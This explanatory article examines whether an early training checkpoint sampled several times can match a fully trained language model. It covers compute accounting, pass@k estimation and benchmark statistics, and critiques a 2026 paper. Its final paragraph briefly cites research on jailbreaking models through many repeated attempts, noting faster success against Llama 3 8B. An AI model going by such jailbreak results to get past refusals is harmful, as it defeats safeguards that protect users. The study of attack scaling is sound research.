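# Stopping training early and sampling more: when an earlier checkpoint matches a fully trained language model

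## The idea: stop training earlier and sample more

Developers train a language model once, which for a large model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. They then run it every time somebody wants an answer, which is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, so researchers measure both in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Stopping training early and sampling more shifts computation from training to inference. The developer ends the training run before its planned finish and makes up for the weaker model by running it several times on each question.

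### A training run and the copies it leaves behind

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that start out random. At each training step, the training program gives the network a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more likely. A long run takes hundreds of thousands of steps and processes trillions of tokens.

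The training program periodically saves the model's parameters to disk. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete working model that can be loaded and questioned like the finished one. Developers keep checkpoints in case training crashes, and researchers use them to study how abilities develop. One of the most thorough public sets belongs to Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved each model at the start, at ten points during the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. This produced 154 checkpoints per model over about 300 billion tokens of training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models pick up skills, used Pythia and three other families with public checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360. Developers of the largest models rarely publish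 their checkpoints, so most of what outsiders know about early checkpoints comes from small models.

The fully trained model is the checkpoint at the end of the planned run. The developer chooses where that run ends, so "fully" can be misleading. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *TinyLlama*, first trained their 1.1-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, then found faults in their code and trained it again on 2 trillion. The model from the shorter run scored slightly higher on average across seven commonsense tests, 53.63 against 52.99, but the corrected code and a change in the data may also have affected the result. Even the shorter run used about 1,800 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 or so suggested by the Chinchilla rule of thumb for allocating training compute efficiently.

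Training also brings less and less as it goes on. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that really come next. For a model of fixed size, the standard formula that Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, build on comes down to

loss = floor + c / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens, and the floor, c and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Take β = 0.5 for easy arithmetic. Halving the distance to the floor then takes four times as many tokens, and halving it again takes sixteen times as many as at the start. Researchers fit the formula to many separate runs, so it describes the path of any single run only roughly, and test scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. But a learning curve, the graph of a model's score against its training so far,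 usually does rise steeply and then flatten. The flat stretch is what makes early stopping tempting, since it can use up most of the compute and add little to the score.

### Several answers from one model

To generate text, a program picks one token using the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it always picks the most probable token, the same question should get the same answer every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, each try can come out differently, sometimes with a different method and result. A setting called temperature controls how often the draws depart from the most probable token. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested a code-writing model with 679 million parameters and found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best with one try at each problem, while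 0.8 worked best with a hundred. A higher temperature helps when there are many tries because it makes them more varied, and near-identical tries add little.

Repeated sampling means drawing k independent outputs from the same model for the same question. The measure that goes with it is pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k outputs is correct. Suppose a single output is correct with probability p. It is then wrong with probability 1 − p, and k independent outputs are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

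pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, the formula gives 10% at k = 1, 19% at k = 2, 34% at k = 4 and 57% at k = 8. Each further sample adds less, with the second adding 9 percentage points and the eighth just under 5. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 128 competition mathematics problems with the Pythia models. On each problem, the chance that every try failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts.

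A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, some easy and some hard, and its pass@k is the average of the questions' pass@k values. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, had very different chances of solving with one sample. Applying the formula to their figures gives the eight-sample column below.

| Problem | One sample | Eight samples |
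|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | almost 100% |
| Add up the odd numbers that stand in even positions | 17% | 77% |
| Decode a string whose letters rotate in groups of three | 0.5% | 4% |
| Average | 36% | 60% |

Applying the formula to each question and averaging the results gives 60% at k = 8, while putting the average, 36%, into the formula gives 97%. Roberts and colleagues show that using the average never underestimates the result and overestimates it whenever questions differ in difficulty. Extra samples help most on questions of medium difficulty. They add almost nothing on questions the model nearly always gets right, and eight samples barely help on questions it nearly always gets wrong.

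### The claim

Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, combine the flat learning curve with extra sampling. They claim that a checkpoint from partway through a run, with k samples per question, can equal or beat the fully trained model with one sample. The early checkpoint takes much less compute to train (they report reductions of up to 92%) but more to run. A developer should therefore choose the stopping point and the number of samples together, counting training and inference compute in one total.

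Amer and colleagues posted the paper in January 2026 and published it that July in *Findings of the ACL*, a companion volume to the main yearly conference on computational linguistics. All six authors work in Huawei's Ascend team in Toronto, and two also belong to the University of Waterloo. They start from the amount of computing time that training takes, noting that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU hours.

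Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that any model that gives every possible text a probability above zero will solve every problem if it has unlimited tries. Even a checkpoint from the first hour of training would do, so the claim that an earlier checkpoint can match a finished model is only meaningful if the number of samples, k, is small. Amer and colleagues use values of k from 2 to 64, and eight in their headline result. Eight might be enough because an early checkpoint that answers a question correctly one time in ten is as likely to get it right at least once in eight samples as a finished model that succeeds 57% of the time is on its only try.

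Four benchmarks supply most of the evidence.

- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each comes with unit tests, small automatic checks that a correct program passes. One problem is worth 0.6 of a percentage point.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 school mathematics problems in words, which take two to eight steps to solve.
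- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Many researchers use only MATH-500, a selection of 500 that OpenAI made, according to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026).
- DROP has questions about a passage of text that call for steps such as counting or simple arithmetic.

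These tests are old for the field. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. In September 2026, *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) reported 97.1% on MATH-500 for a model with only 7 billion parameters, so extra samples could add almost nothing. Amer and colleagues mostly study much weaker models. The first version of TinyLlama solved 9.15% of HumanEval with a single output, which is 15 problems out of 164. Their results therefore show how the trade works when there is a lot of room for improvement, and results for a strong model on an easy test would look different.

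### What such a claim depends on

Whether an early checkpoint with extra samples can replace the finished model depends on whether anyone can pick out the right answer among the samples, how the finished model would score with the same number of samples, and how many answers the developer will have to serve.

A question counts as solved under pass@k if at least one of the k outputs is correct. A user wants one answer, so someone or something, called the verifier, has to find a correct one. The verifier can be a set of unit tests, a vote among the samples, or a second model that scores them, like the one Cobbe and colleagues trained for GSM8K. Brown and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from precision, how often one can identify the correct samples. The difference hardly matters for formal proofs, because a proof checker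 can check every sample. Without a checker, most of the gain from extra samples can be lost. Chen and colleagues had a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample, and 77.5% with a hundred samples and the unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, it solved 44.5%, which is about a sixth of the improvement. The unit tests they used to choose samples are the same ones HumanEval uses to grade answers, and a programmer who asks for a new function often has no tests.

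Comparing eight samples from the early checkpoint with one from the finished model also favours the early checkpoint, because a developer could sample the finished model eight times too. Suppose the early checkpoint succeeds on a question 10% of the time and the finished model 30%. With eight samples, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 57% for the early checkpoint and 94% for the finished model. Amer and colleagues say that the fully trained TinyLlama scores higher with the same number of samples, but that this gain requires much more training. Their claim is about the compute needed to reach a given score, and it does not imply that the early checkpoint is the better model.

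Sometimes the early checkpoint may be better at equal k. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same school problems. Its score with a single guess rose for most of the run, but its score with a hundred guesses peaked within the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, which left the model's samples covering too few different solutions. Overfitting is a known danger when training repeatedly on a small dataset, so the same may not happen in a long run on mostly fresh text. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version in ordinary pre-training, the long first phase on general text. Late in the run of Meta's 2.5-billion-parameter model, pass@1 kept improving while pass@16 levelled off or declined. Where pass@k behaves like this, the last part of the run mostly makes the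 model more reliable on problems it could already solve in a few tries, so a developer who intends to sample anyway loses little by skipping it.

Whether this saves compute overall also depends on how much the model is used. Stopping early saves compute once, but the extra samples use more compute on every answer, and generating eight outputs takes about eight times as much as generating one. A laboratory that wants a model for a few thousand hard problems may never use up what it saved. A public chatbot with millions of users probably will, and from then on the early checkpoint uses more compute in total. Amer and colleagues reply that developers keep replacing their models, so only the use between replacements counts. That helps a team that retrains every few months much more than one that serves the same model for years. With heavy enough use, it makes sense to train longer instead, so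 that each answer needs less compute.

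## Adding up training and inference compute

Stopping training early and sampling more saves training compute but uses more compute for each answer. The two amounts can be compared in FLOPs, which can be estimated roughly from just the model's size and the number of tokens it processes.

### What one token costs

A language model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs to process each token, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. This computation is a forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes.

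Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. At every layer, the program has to work out the effect of changing the parameters and also the effect of changing the layer's inputs. Together the two passes come to 2N + 4N = 6N FLOPs per training token, so for a run of D tokens

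training compute ≈ 6ND

inference compute ≈ 2N × tokens processed.

Training TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. At inference, the model uses 2.2 billion FLOPs per token it processes, a third of the compute used per training token.

These counts are rough because they leave out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. This work grows with the length of the text. *CWM* gives the missing term as 6SdL FLOPs per training token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token, and L is the number of layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, drops the term because it is small unless the text is very long compared with d. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, give the dimensions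 of seven models from the chip maker Cerebras, all trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Attention adds about 14% to 6N for the smallest model, which has 111 million parameters, and about 3% for the largest, which has 13 billion. The training totals that Dey and colleagues report for their three largest models are between 15% and 28% above 6ND. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), ignoring the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, also biases the count for small models.

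Such errors matter when comparing different models, but they cancel between two checkpoints of the same model because every training token takes the same compute. For the full run of Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, Amer and colleagues count 3.43 × 10^21 FLOPs, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^21, and Dey and colleagues count 6.1 × 10^21. By any of these counts, the checkpoint at step 80,000 of 143,000 has used 56% of the compute. This share is the training ratio, r.

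### The break-even volume

In 2023, Dey and colleagues proposed adding the FLOPs of pre-training to the FLOPs a model would need to process all the tokens expected at inference. They used this total to compare their models with Pythia's at 20 billion, 200 billion and 2 trillion inference tokens. Their model with 6.7 billion parameters and Pythia's with 2.8 billion took about the same compute to train and reached similar losses, 1.70 and 1.72. At 2 FLOPs per parameter for each inference token, the totals are still close after 20 billion tokens, 6.6 × 10^21 and 6.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. After 2 trillion tokens, the larger model has used nearly twice as much compute, 33 × 10^21 FLOPs against 17 × 10^21.

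Amer and colleagues apply the same kind of sum to two checkpoints of one model. (Roberts and colleagues, by contrast, set separate limits on training compute and on compute per served token, so neither can pay for the other.) Since both checkpoints have N parameters, it is simplest to count everything in units of one inference token, 2N FLOPs. Let ρ be the cost of a training token in these units, V the number of tokens the finished model would process to serve its users, and λ the inference multiplier, which is how many times more compute the early checkpoint needs to serve the same requests. The totals are then

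finished model: ρD + V

early checkpoint: rρD + λV

The early checkpoint uses no more compute than the finished model as long as rρD + λV ≤ ρD + V. Moving the terms in V to one side gives (λ − 1)V ≤ ρ(1 − r)D, with the extra inference on the left and the saved training on the right. Dividing by λ − 1 gives

V ≤ ρ(1 − r)/(λ − 1) × D.

The largest V that satisfies this is the break-even volume, and the count toward it restarts with each retraining. If the finished model would also draw several samples per request, its own multiplier replaces the 1 in λ − 1, which raises the break-even volume. Amer and colleagues say V covers all inference tokens, including those in the extra samples. But their algebra multiplies V by λ, so the result only holds if V counts the tokens from one sample per request.

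They set ρ to 6, saying that a training token takes about six times as much compute as an inference token, counting the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update, which changes the parameters. They cite Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. But *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives 6N FLOPs for a training token and about a third of that for a forward pass, so the ratio is 3. They probably mistook the coefficient in 6N for the ratio.

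The optimizer update is far too small to make up the difference, because it happens once per training step and each step covers many tokens. Dey and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 1.08 million tokens per step, so even an update that took 100 FLOPs per parameter would add only about 0.0001N per token. Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. This takes at most one more forward pass, which would raise ρ to at most 4. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* also uses a ρ of 3.

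With ρ = 3, every break-even volume is half as large. Amer and colleagues illustrate their bound with four cases, all for a training run of 3 trillion tokens:

| r | λ | Break-even tokens, ρ = 6 | Break-even tokens, ρ = 3 | Answers of 1,024 tokens, ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 1.54 trillion | 0.77 trillion | 0.75 billion |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.96 trillion | 0.48 trillion | 0.47 billion |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 54 trillion | 27 trillion | 26 billion |
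| 0.2 | 1.2 | 72 trillion | 36 trillion | 35 billion |

The last case, with ρ = 6, gives the paper's main claim that the saved training compute can cover extra sampling on about 70 billion answers.

### What extra samples add to each answer

A multiplier of 1.2 allows 35 times as much use as a multiplier of 8, so the headline depends mostly on λ. To answer a prompt of P tokens with an output of O tokens, a model processes P + O tokens. To write k answers to the same prompt, it can process the prompt once, keep the intermediate results and start each answer from there, which makes P + kO tokens. If f is the share of output in an ordinary request, O/(P + O), then

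λ = (P + kO)/(P + O) = 1 + (k − 1)f.

With eight samples, λ = 1.2 requires f = 0.2/7, or just under 3%, so the prompt has to be 34 times as long as the answer. Amer and colleagues give 1,024 tokens as the length of the output, so the prompt would need almost 35,000. Each request would then use 35,840 tokens, and the 72 trillion would cover 2 billion answers instead of 70 billion, or 1 billion with ρ = 3. If the 1,024 tokens include the prompt, the corrected figure of 35 billion answers is still correct, but each answer is only 29 tokens long. In their experiments, the prompts had at most 1,024 tokens and the outputs at most 512. With both at the maximum, eight samples give λ = 3.3.

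λ is close to 1.2 for some uses, such as answering a short question about a long document. A coding assistant also reads a lot and writes little, but it works in many steps, and its attempts soon open different files. After that, they share only the beginning of the prompt, and λ rises back towards k.

The formula also assumes that the early checkpoint's answers are as long as the finished model's, but they may be longer. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, trained small models to write out their reasoning before answering. Their outputs were 7 to 15 times as long as those of models trained to answer directly, and wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones. Suppose wrong answers are 1.75 times as long. An early checkpoint that is right 10% of the time then writes about 27% more per sample than a finished model that is right 57% of the time,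 and its eight samples use about ten times as much compute as one answer from the finished model. But if a quick test can tell whether an answer is correct, the program can draw samples one at a time and stop at the first success. With a 10% chance of success per sample and a limit of eight, it needs 5.7 samples on average.

Without such a test, a second model often has to score the answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) breaks down the compute used by a reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that turns its output into a score. The extra layer adds almost no compute, so scoring takes about one forward pass over the prompt and every answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, counts tokens "generated or scored" when it adds up the compute for answering a query. In one experiment,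 Amer and colleagues used a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose among answers from a model with 3 billion. Scoring then adds 50% to the compute used for sampling. When output makes up nearly all the tokens, eight scored answers take 12 times as much compute as one unscored answer, and the break-even volume falls by more than a third, regardless of how well the reward model chooses.

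Developers also use compute to find the right checkpoint, because they have to test candidates during the run with several samples each. Amer and colleagues report that including this compute lowers the saving for TinyLlama on HumanEval from 92.44% of training compute to 85.5%. By the standard count, testing checkpoints on a benchmark this small should take almost no compute. The difference between the two savings, 6.9% of the full run, is 9 × 10^20 FLOPs, enough for TinyLlama to process about 420 billion tokens. Testing one checkpoint on all 164 problems with eight samples takes at most 2 million tokens, even if every prompt and output is at maximum length and the prompt is processed again for each sample. Developers would have to run the test about 200,000 times to use up the difference. Even if the lower saving is right, it cuts the break-even volume by less than a tenth.

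### How long the saving lasts

TinyLlama's main result has r = 0.0756 and k = 8. Stopping at that point saves 92.44% of the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs needed for full training, or 1.2 × 10^22. Each output token that reaches a user comes with seven others from the extra samples, which take 7 × 2.2 billion = 15.4 billion FLOPs to generate. Prompt tokens don't affect this calculation because either checkpoint reads the prompt once. The saving therefore covers the extra samples for about 0.8 trillion output tokens that reach users, or about 1.6 billion answers of 500 tokens each.

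Few organisations use that much. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that more than 2,000 enterprises had each used over 100 billion tokens of Google's models in the previous twelve months, and nearly 500 cloud customers had each used more than 1 trillion. A company that generated 100 billion tokens a year with TinyLlama would take eight years to reach break-even, and one that generated a trillion would take about ten months. Both would take longer if their token counts included prompts, as Google's do. So for a small model that one company runs for itself, the early checkpoint could easily use less compute than the fully trained one for as long as the company uses the model.

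By contrast, Google's APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models, were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in July 2026, according to Pichai. The figure was nearly 32 billion by late October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the APIs process 0.8 trillion tokens in 25 minutes. But this traffic is spread over many models, most of them probably far larger than TinyLlama and trained on more text.

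Figures for a single model give a fairer comparison. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-priced model, on 18 November 2026, and by 4 December it had processed 100 trillion tokens through the APIs, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That is about 6 trillion a day. Suppose its training run had 36 trillion tokens, the figure that Amer and colleagues list for Alibaba's Qwen3, and that Google had stopped at 7.56% of the run and served eight samples. How soon the model reached break-even would depend on how much of the traffic was output:

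| Output as a share of tokens | λ | Break-even tokens | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 14 trillion | 2 days |
| 10% | 1.7 | 143 trillion | 23 days |
| 2.9% | 1.2 | 499 trillion | 80 days |

A longer training run would lengthen these times in proportion. But stopping at 7.56% is a generous assumption for a large model, since TinyLlama was trained on very many tokens per parameter and so had a long flat stretch to cut. If Google could stop no earlier than halfway, the times would shrink by almost half. For a popular model, the saving would run out within weeks or a few months, so Amer and colleagues' argument about frequent replacement would apply only to models replaced within about that time.

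### Money and waiting time

The same number of FLOPs can cost very different amounts of money. During inference, a model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads every parameter from memory to do only two operations with it. Reading memory is slow compared with arithmetic, so much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused. Training processes thousands of tokens together and uses each parameter many times per read. Providers recover some of this efficiency by batching many users' requests. Eight samples for one prompt can be batched too, and on a mostly idle chip they may take hardly longer than one.

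To compare monetary costs, a developer can use the same break-even formula with ρ measured in chip time. If a chip performs FLOPs five times more slowly when generating text than when training, ρ falls from 3 to 0.6, and the break-even volume falls to a fifth. Amer and colleagues estimate that early stopping cuts TinyLlama's training from 1,657 GPU-days to 127, and its cost from about $135,000 to $10,000 at Microsoft Azure prices. Serving 0.8 trillion tokens would require generating 5.5 trillion extra ones, and each GPU would have to generate about 42,000 tokens a second to do that within the 1,530 GPU-days saved. At 5,000 tokens a second, the extra sampling would use up the saved GPU time after about 94 billion served tokens.

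Prices also aren't proportional to FLOPs. Faisal (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks*, gives Neon's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, although a token of either kind takes about 2N FLOPs. For the request with λ = 1.2, whose prompt was 34 times as long as its answer, eight answers cost 1.9 times as much as one at these prices, even if the customer pays for the prompt only once. Using 1.9 instead of 1.2 for λ in the formula reduces the break-even volume to less than a quarter of its previous value.

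Sampling costs less on chips that would otherwise be idle. A company that owns enough chips for its busiest hour can run extra samples at night for little more than the price of the electricity, provided nobody needs the answers immediately. Google could not do much of this in July 2026, when Pichai told investors that the company was still "supply constrained", because extra samples would have taken chips away from paying customers.

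Users also care about latency, the time they wait for an answer. Amer and colleagues reply to this concern that k is small and the break-even volume is large, but a user can't work out the wait from either fact. If the samples run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest of them and then for the verifier. Running them one after another and stopping at the first correct answer saves compute, but eight samples can then take eight times as long as one.

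### How much to spend on each

Epoch AI concludes that a laboratory should divide its compute roughly equally between training and inference. The argument starts from a rule of thumb that, for many tasks, a developer can cut training compute tenfold and keep the same performance by raising inference compute about tenfold, or the reverse. Repeated sampling is one way to make that trade. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If it raises training to 10 units, it can cut inference to 10, which reduces the total from 101 units to 20.

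The rule generalises to trades that are not one for one. If cutting training compute by a factor of 10^β means raising inference compute by a factor of 10^α, total compute is lowest when training makes up a share α/(α + β) of it. At that minimum, a very small trade in either direction leaves the total unchanged. Trading training for inference adds inference compute in proportion to α times the amount already used, and removes training compute in proportion to β times the amount already used, so the two products must be equal. Epoch AI gives an example with α = 2, β = 1 and a starting total of 300 units. Starting from an equal split, shifting some compute from inference to training lowers the total to 283 at the same performance. Starting from the optimal split of 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same shift raises it to 315. For the optimal amount of one kind of compute to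 be at least ten times the other, α would have to be at least ten times β or at most a tenth of it, and Epoch AI finds no evidence of trades that uneven.

The argument assumes that laboratories can foresee demand, and it leaves out the falling price of compute and the difference in memory use between training and inference. Epoch AI does not expect these simplifications to change the broad conclusion. It is more concerned that developers might use up the available trades between training and inference compute. The trade only has to be possible near the choices a laboratory is making, but Epoch AI wrote in a later essay that it usually spans only a few orders of magnitude.

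At the time of the first essay, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. If training on one token takes as much compute as generating three, a year of that output took roughly as much compute as training on 10 trillion tokens. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put the company's total at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, which is more than 100 trillion a day. For models of equal size, one day of that traffic takes about as much compute as a training run of 36 trillion tokens. This comparison is crude because Google serves models of many sizes and also uses compute on experiments and other kinds of training. But if inference dominates to anything like this extent, Epoch AI's argument favours longer training and fewer samples.

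It is already hard for the early checkpoint to save compute when the finished model's inference uses as much compute as its training. The early checkpoint uses less total compute only if the finished model's inference compute is below (1 − r)/(λ − 1) times its training compute, a limit that does not depend on ρ. For r = 0.0756 and λ = 8, the limit is 13%. If a laboratory used one unit on training and one on inference, switching to the early checkpoint would raise its total from 2 units to about 8.1. With λ = 1.2, the total would fall to about 1.3. When training and inference use equal compute, taking eight samples saves compute only if output makes up less than about 13% of the tokens in an ordinary request.

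## Measuring and predicting what extra samples gain

To choose how many samples to draw, a developer has to know how much a given number, such as eight, would raise a checkpoint's score. The developer can measure this directly, or score the checkpoint at a few small sample counts and extrapolate. Measuring is simple, though noisy on a benchmark as small as HumanEval, and extrapolating can give badly wrong estimates.

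### Measuring pass@k

The obvious method is to draw k outputs for each problem and count the problems with at least one correct output. Each problem then contributes only a yes or a no, and the score depends a good deal on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw more outputs than k and reuse them. For values of k up to 100, they drew 200 outputs per problem. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n independent outputs for each problem, with n at least as large as k.
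2. Count the correct outputs, s.
3. Estimate the problem's pass@k as 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.
4. Average the estimates over all problems.

The fraction in step 3 is the share of possible groups of k outputs that contain no correct output. If 2 of 20 outputs are correct, 35% of the groups of eight contain neither, so the estimate of pass@8 is 65%.

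Chen and colleagues show that substituting s/n for the success rate p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. The formula flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. For a problem with p = 0.1 and 20 outputs, the estimate at k = 8 averages 51%, but the true value is 57%.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends an n between two and four times k. Suppose every HumanEval problem had p = 0.1. The standard error of pass@8, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, would be 3.9 percentage points with eight outputs per problem and 1.7 with 32.

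### What to hold fixed

A success rate describes a model together with its test set-up. Singh and Singh (2026) point out in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that changing the length limit, the program that extracts the answer or the grader changes the quantity being measured.

The best sampling temperature depends on the model as well as on k. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that a temperature of 0.8 lowered pass@100 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, although Chen and colleagues had found it the best setting at k = 100 for a smaller model. The best temperature may also differ between an early checkpoint and a finished model, so to compare them fairly, researchers need to either tune it for each or use the same temperature for both and report that they did.

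A model that has only learned to continue text often keeps writing after it has answered, so Chen and colleagues cut each output off where the model starts a new function or class. Weak tests also inflate scores, especially at larger k, because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) regraded HumanEval outputs with stricter tests, and scores fell by up to 19.3% at k = 1 and up to 28.9% at k = 100.

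Amer and colleagues used one temperature, 0.8, and one length limit in their main experiments. But for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 80,000, they report 8.5% on HumanEval with one output and 6.47% with four. Four tries from the same set-up cannot succeed less often than one unless the results are very noisy. Amer and colleagues may have generated the single outputs differently, for example by always taking the most probable token.

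### Error bars on a small benchmark

An error bar can describe how well a developer knows the score on these particular problems, or how well the score predicts performance on other problems of the same kind. More outputs per problem shrink the first error towards zero. They don't remove the second, because the benchmark still contains only so many problems. For m problems with n outputs each, the variance of the average single-output score is

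(spread of p between problems + average of p(1 − p)/n) / m.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got an average score of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third as much. Researchers usually avoid this mistake by computing pass@k for each problem and taking the standard error from the spread of those values, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does.

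Amer and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds and report an average standard deviation of about 0.1, which reflects variation from random sampling but not from the choice of problems. Their main result on HumanEval is a gain of 0.45 points over the fully trained model, which is less than one of the benchmark's 164 problems.

The textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the questions, did no better. The Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, and simple Bayesian intervals were reliable. For TinyLlama's 15 correct answers on HumanEval,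 or 9.15%, the Wilson interval runs from 5.6% to 14.5%. It also handles a score of zero, where the textbook interval has zero width. TinyLlama's 0% on MATH-500 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%.

Some of Amer and colleagues' scores seem to come from even fewer questions. They report MATH-500 results for FineMath, a model with 3 billion parameters, at four points in its further training on mathematics. Every score is a multiple of 1/93, which suggests they used 93 questions. If so, the earliest checkpoint's score of 12.90% with one output is 12 correct answers, with a Wilson interval of 7.5% to 21.2%.

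Comparing two checkpoints problem by problem on the same benchmark gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because problems that both solve or both miss add no noise. Suppose one checkpoint solves 23 HumanEval problems and another solves 15, with 11 in common. The difference is 4.9 points, with a margin of about ±4.7 points when compared problem by problem and about ±6.9 when the scores are treated as independent.

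Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints because the parameters do. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) scored checkpoints from their own pre-training runs. For a 1-billion-parameter model on HumanEval with one output per problem, their rank correlation implies that the later of two checkpoints had the higher score in only about 57% of pairs. Averaging the parameters of the last five checkpoints and scoring the result with pass@16 raised this to about 75%. Without some such smoothing, a developer who picks the highest-scoring early checkpoint is partly selecting for chance.

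### Equal averages, different gains

Extra samples help some problems far more than others, so two models with the same single-output score can gain very different amounts. The table shows four models that all score 10% with one output. Most real benchmarks fall between its first and last rows.

| Success rates across the problems | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
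| 10% on every problem | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Moderate spread, half the problems below 7.4% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 88% |
| Wide spread, half the problems below 0.12% | 10% | 14.5% | 19% | 24% | 38% |
| A tenth certain, the rest impossible | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The same thing happens with real models. Amer and colleagues' fully trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters scores higher on HumanEval than on GSM8K at k = 4 (10.3% against 7.5%), but lower at k = 64 (24.4% against 40.8%). HumanEval has more problems that are far beyond the model.

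### Where the power laws come from

The chance that all k samples fail on a given problem shrinks exponentially with k, but the average failure rate over a benchmark often shrinks much more slowly, as a power law roughly proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. (Researchers usually fit the power law to −log(pass@k), which is nearly equal to the failure rate once the model solves most problems.) Schaeffer and colleagues explain the slower decline by the spread in difficulty across problems.

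After k tries, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those whose success rate per try, p, is below about 1/k, so the failure rate depends on the share of problems with very small p. If the share with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the failure rate is proportional to k^(−b) for large k. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that b = 1, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). With b = 0.5, ten times as many samples cut failures only by a factor of about three. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse under mild conditions: if the failure rate follows a power law in k, the distribution of p must follow a matching power law near p = 0.

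Meta's Llama 3 8B is an exception that fits the explanation. Other researchers had tried to jailbreak several models, that is, to trick them into answering requests they should refuse, with many attempts per request. Success against most models followed a power law, but it rose faster against Llama 3 8B. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had worked on that model at least once within the sampling budget, so there was no large group of requests that almost never worked.

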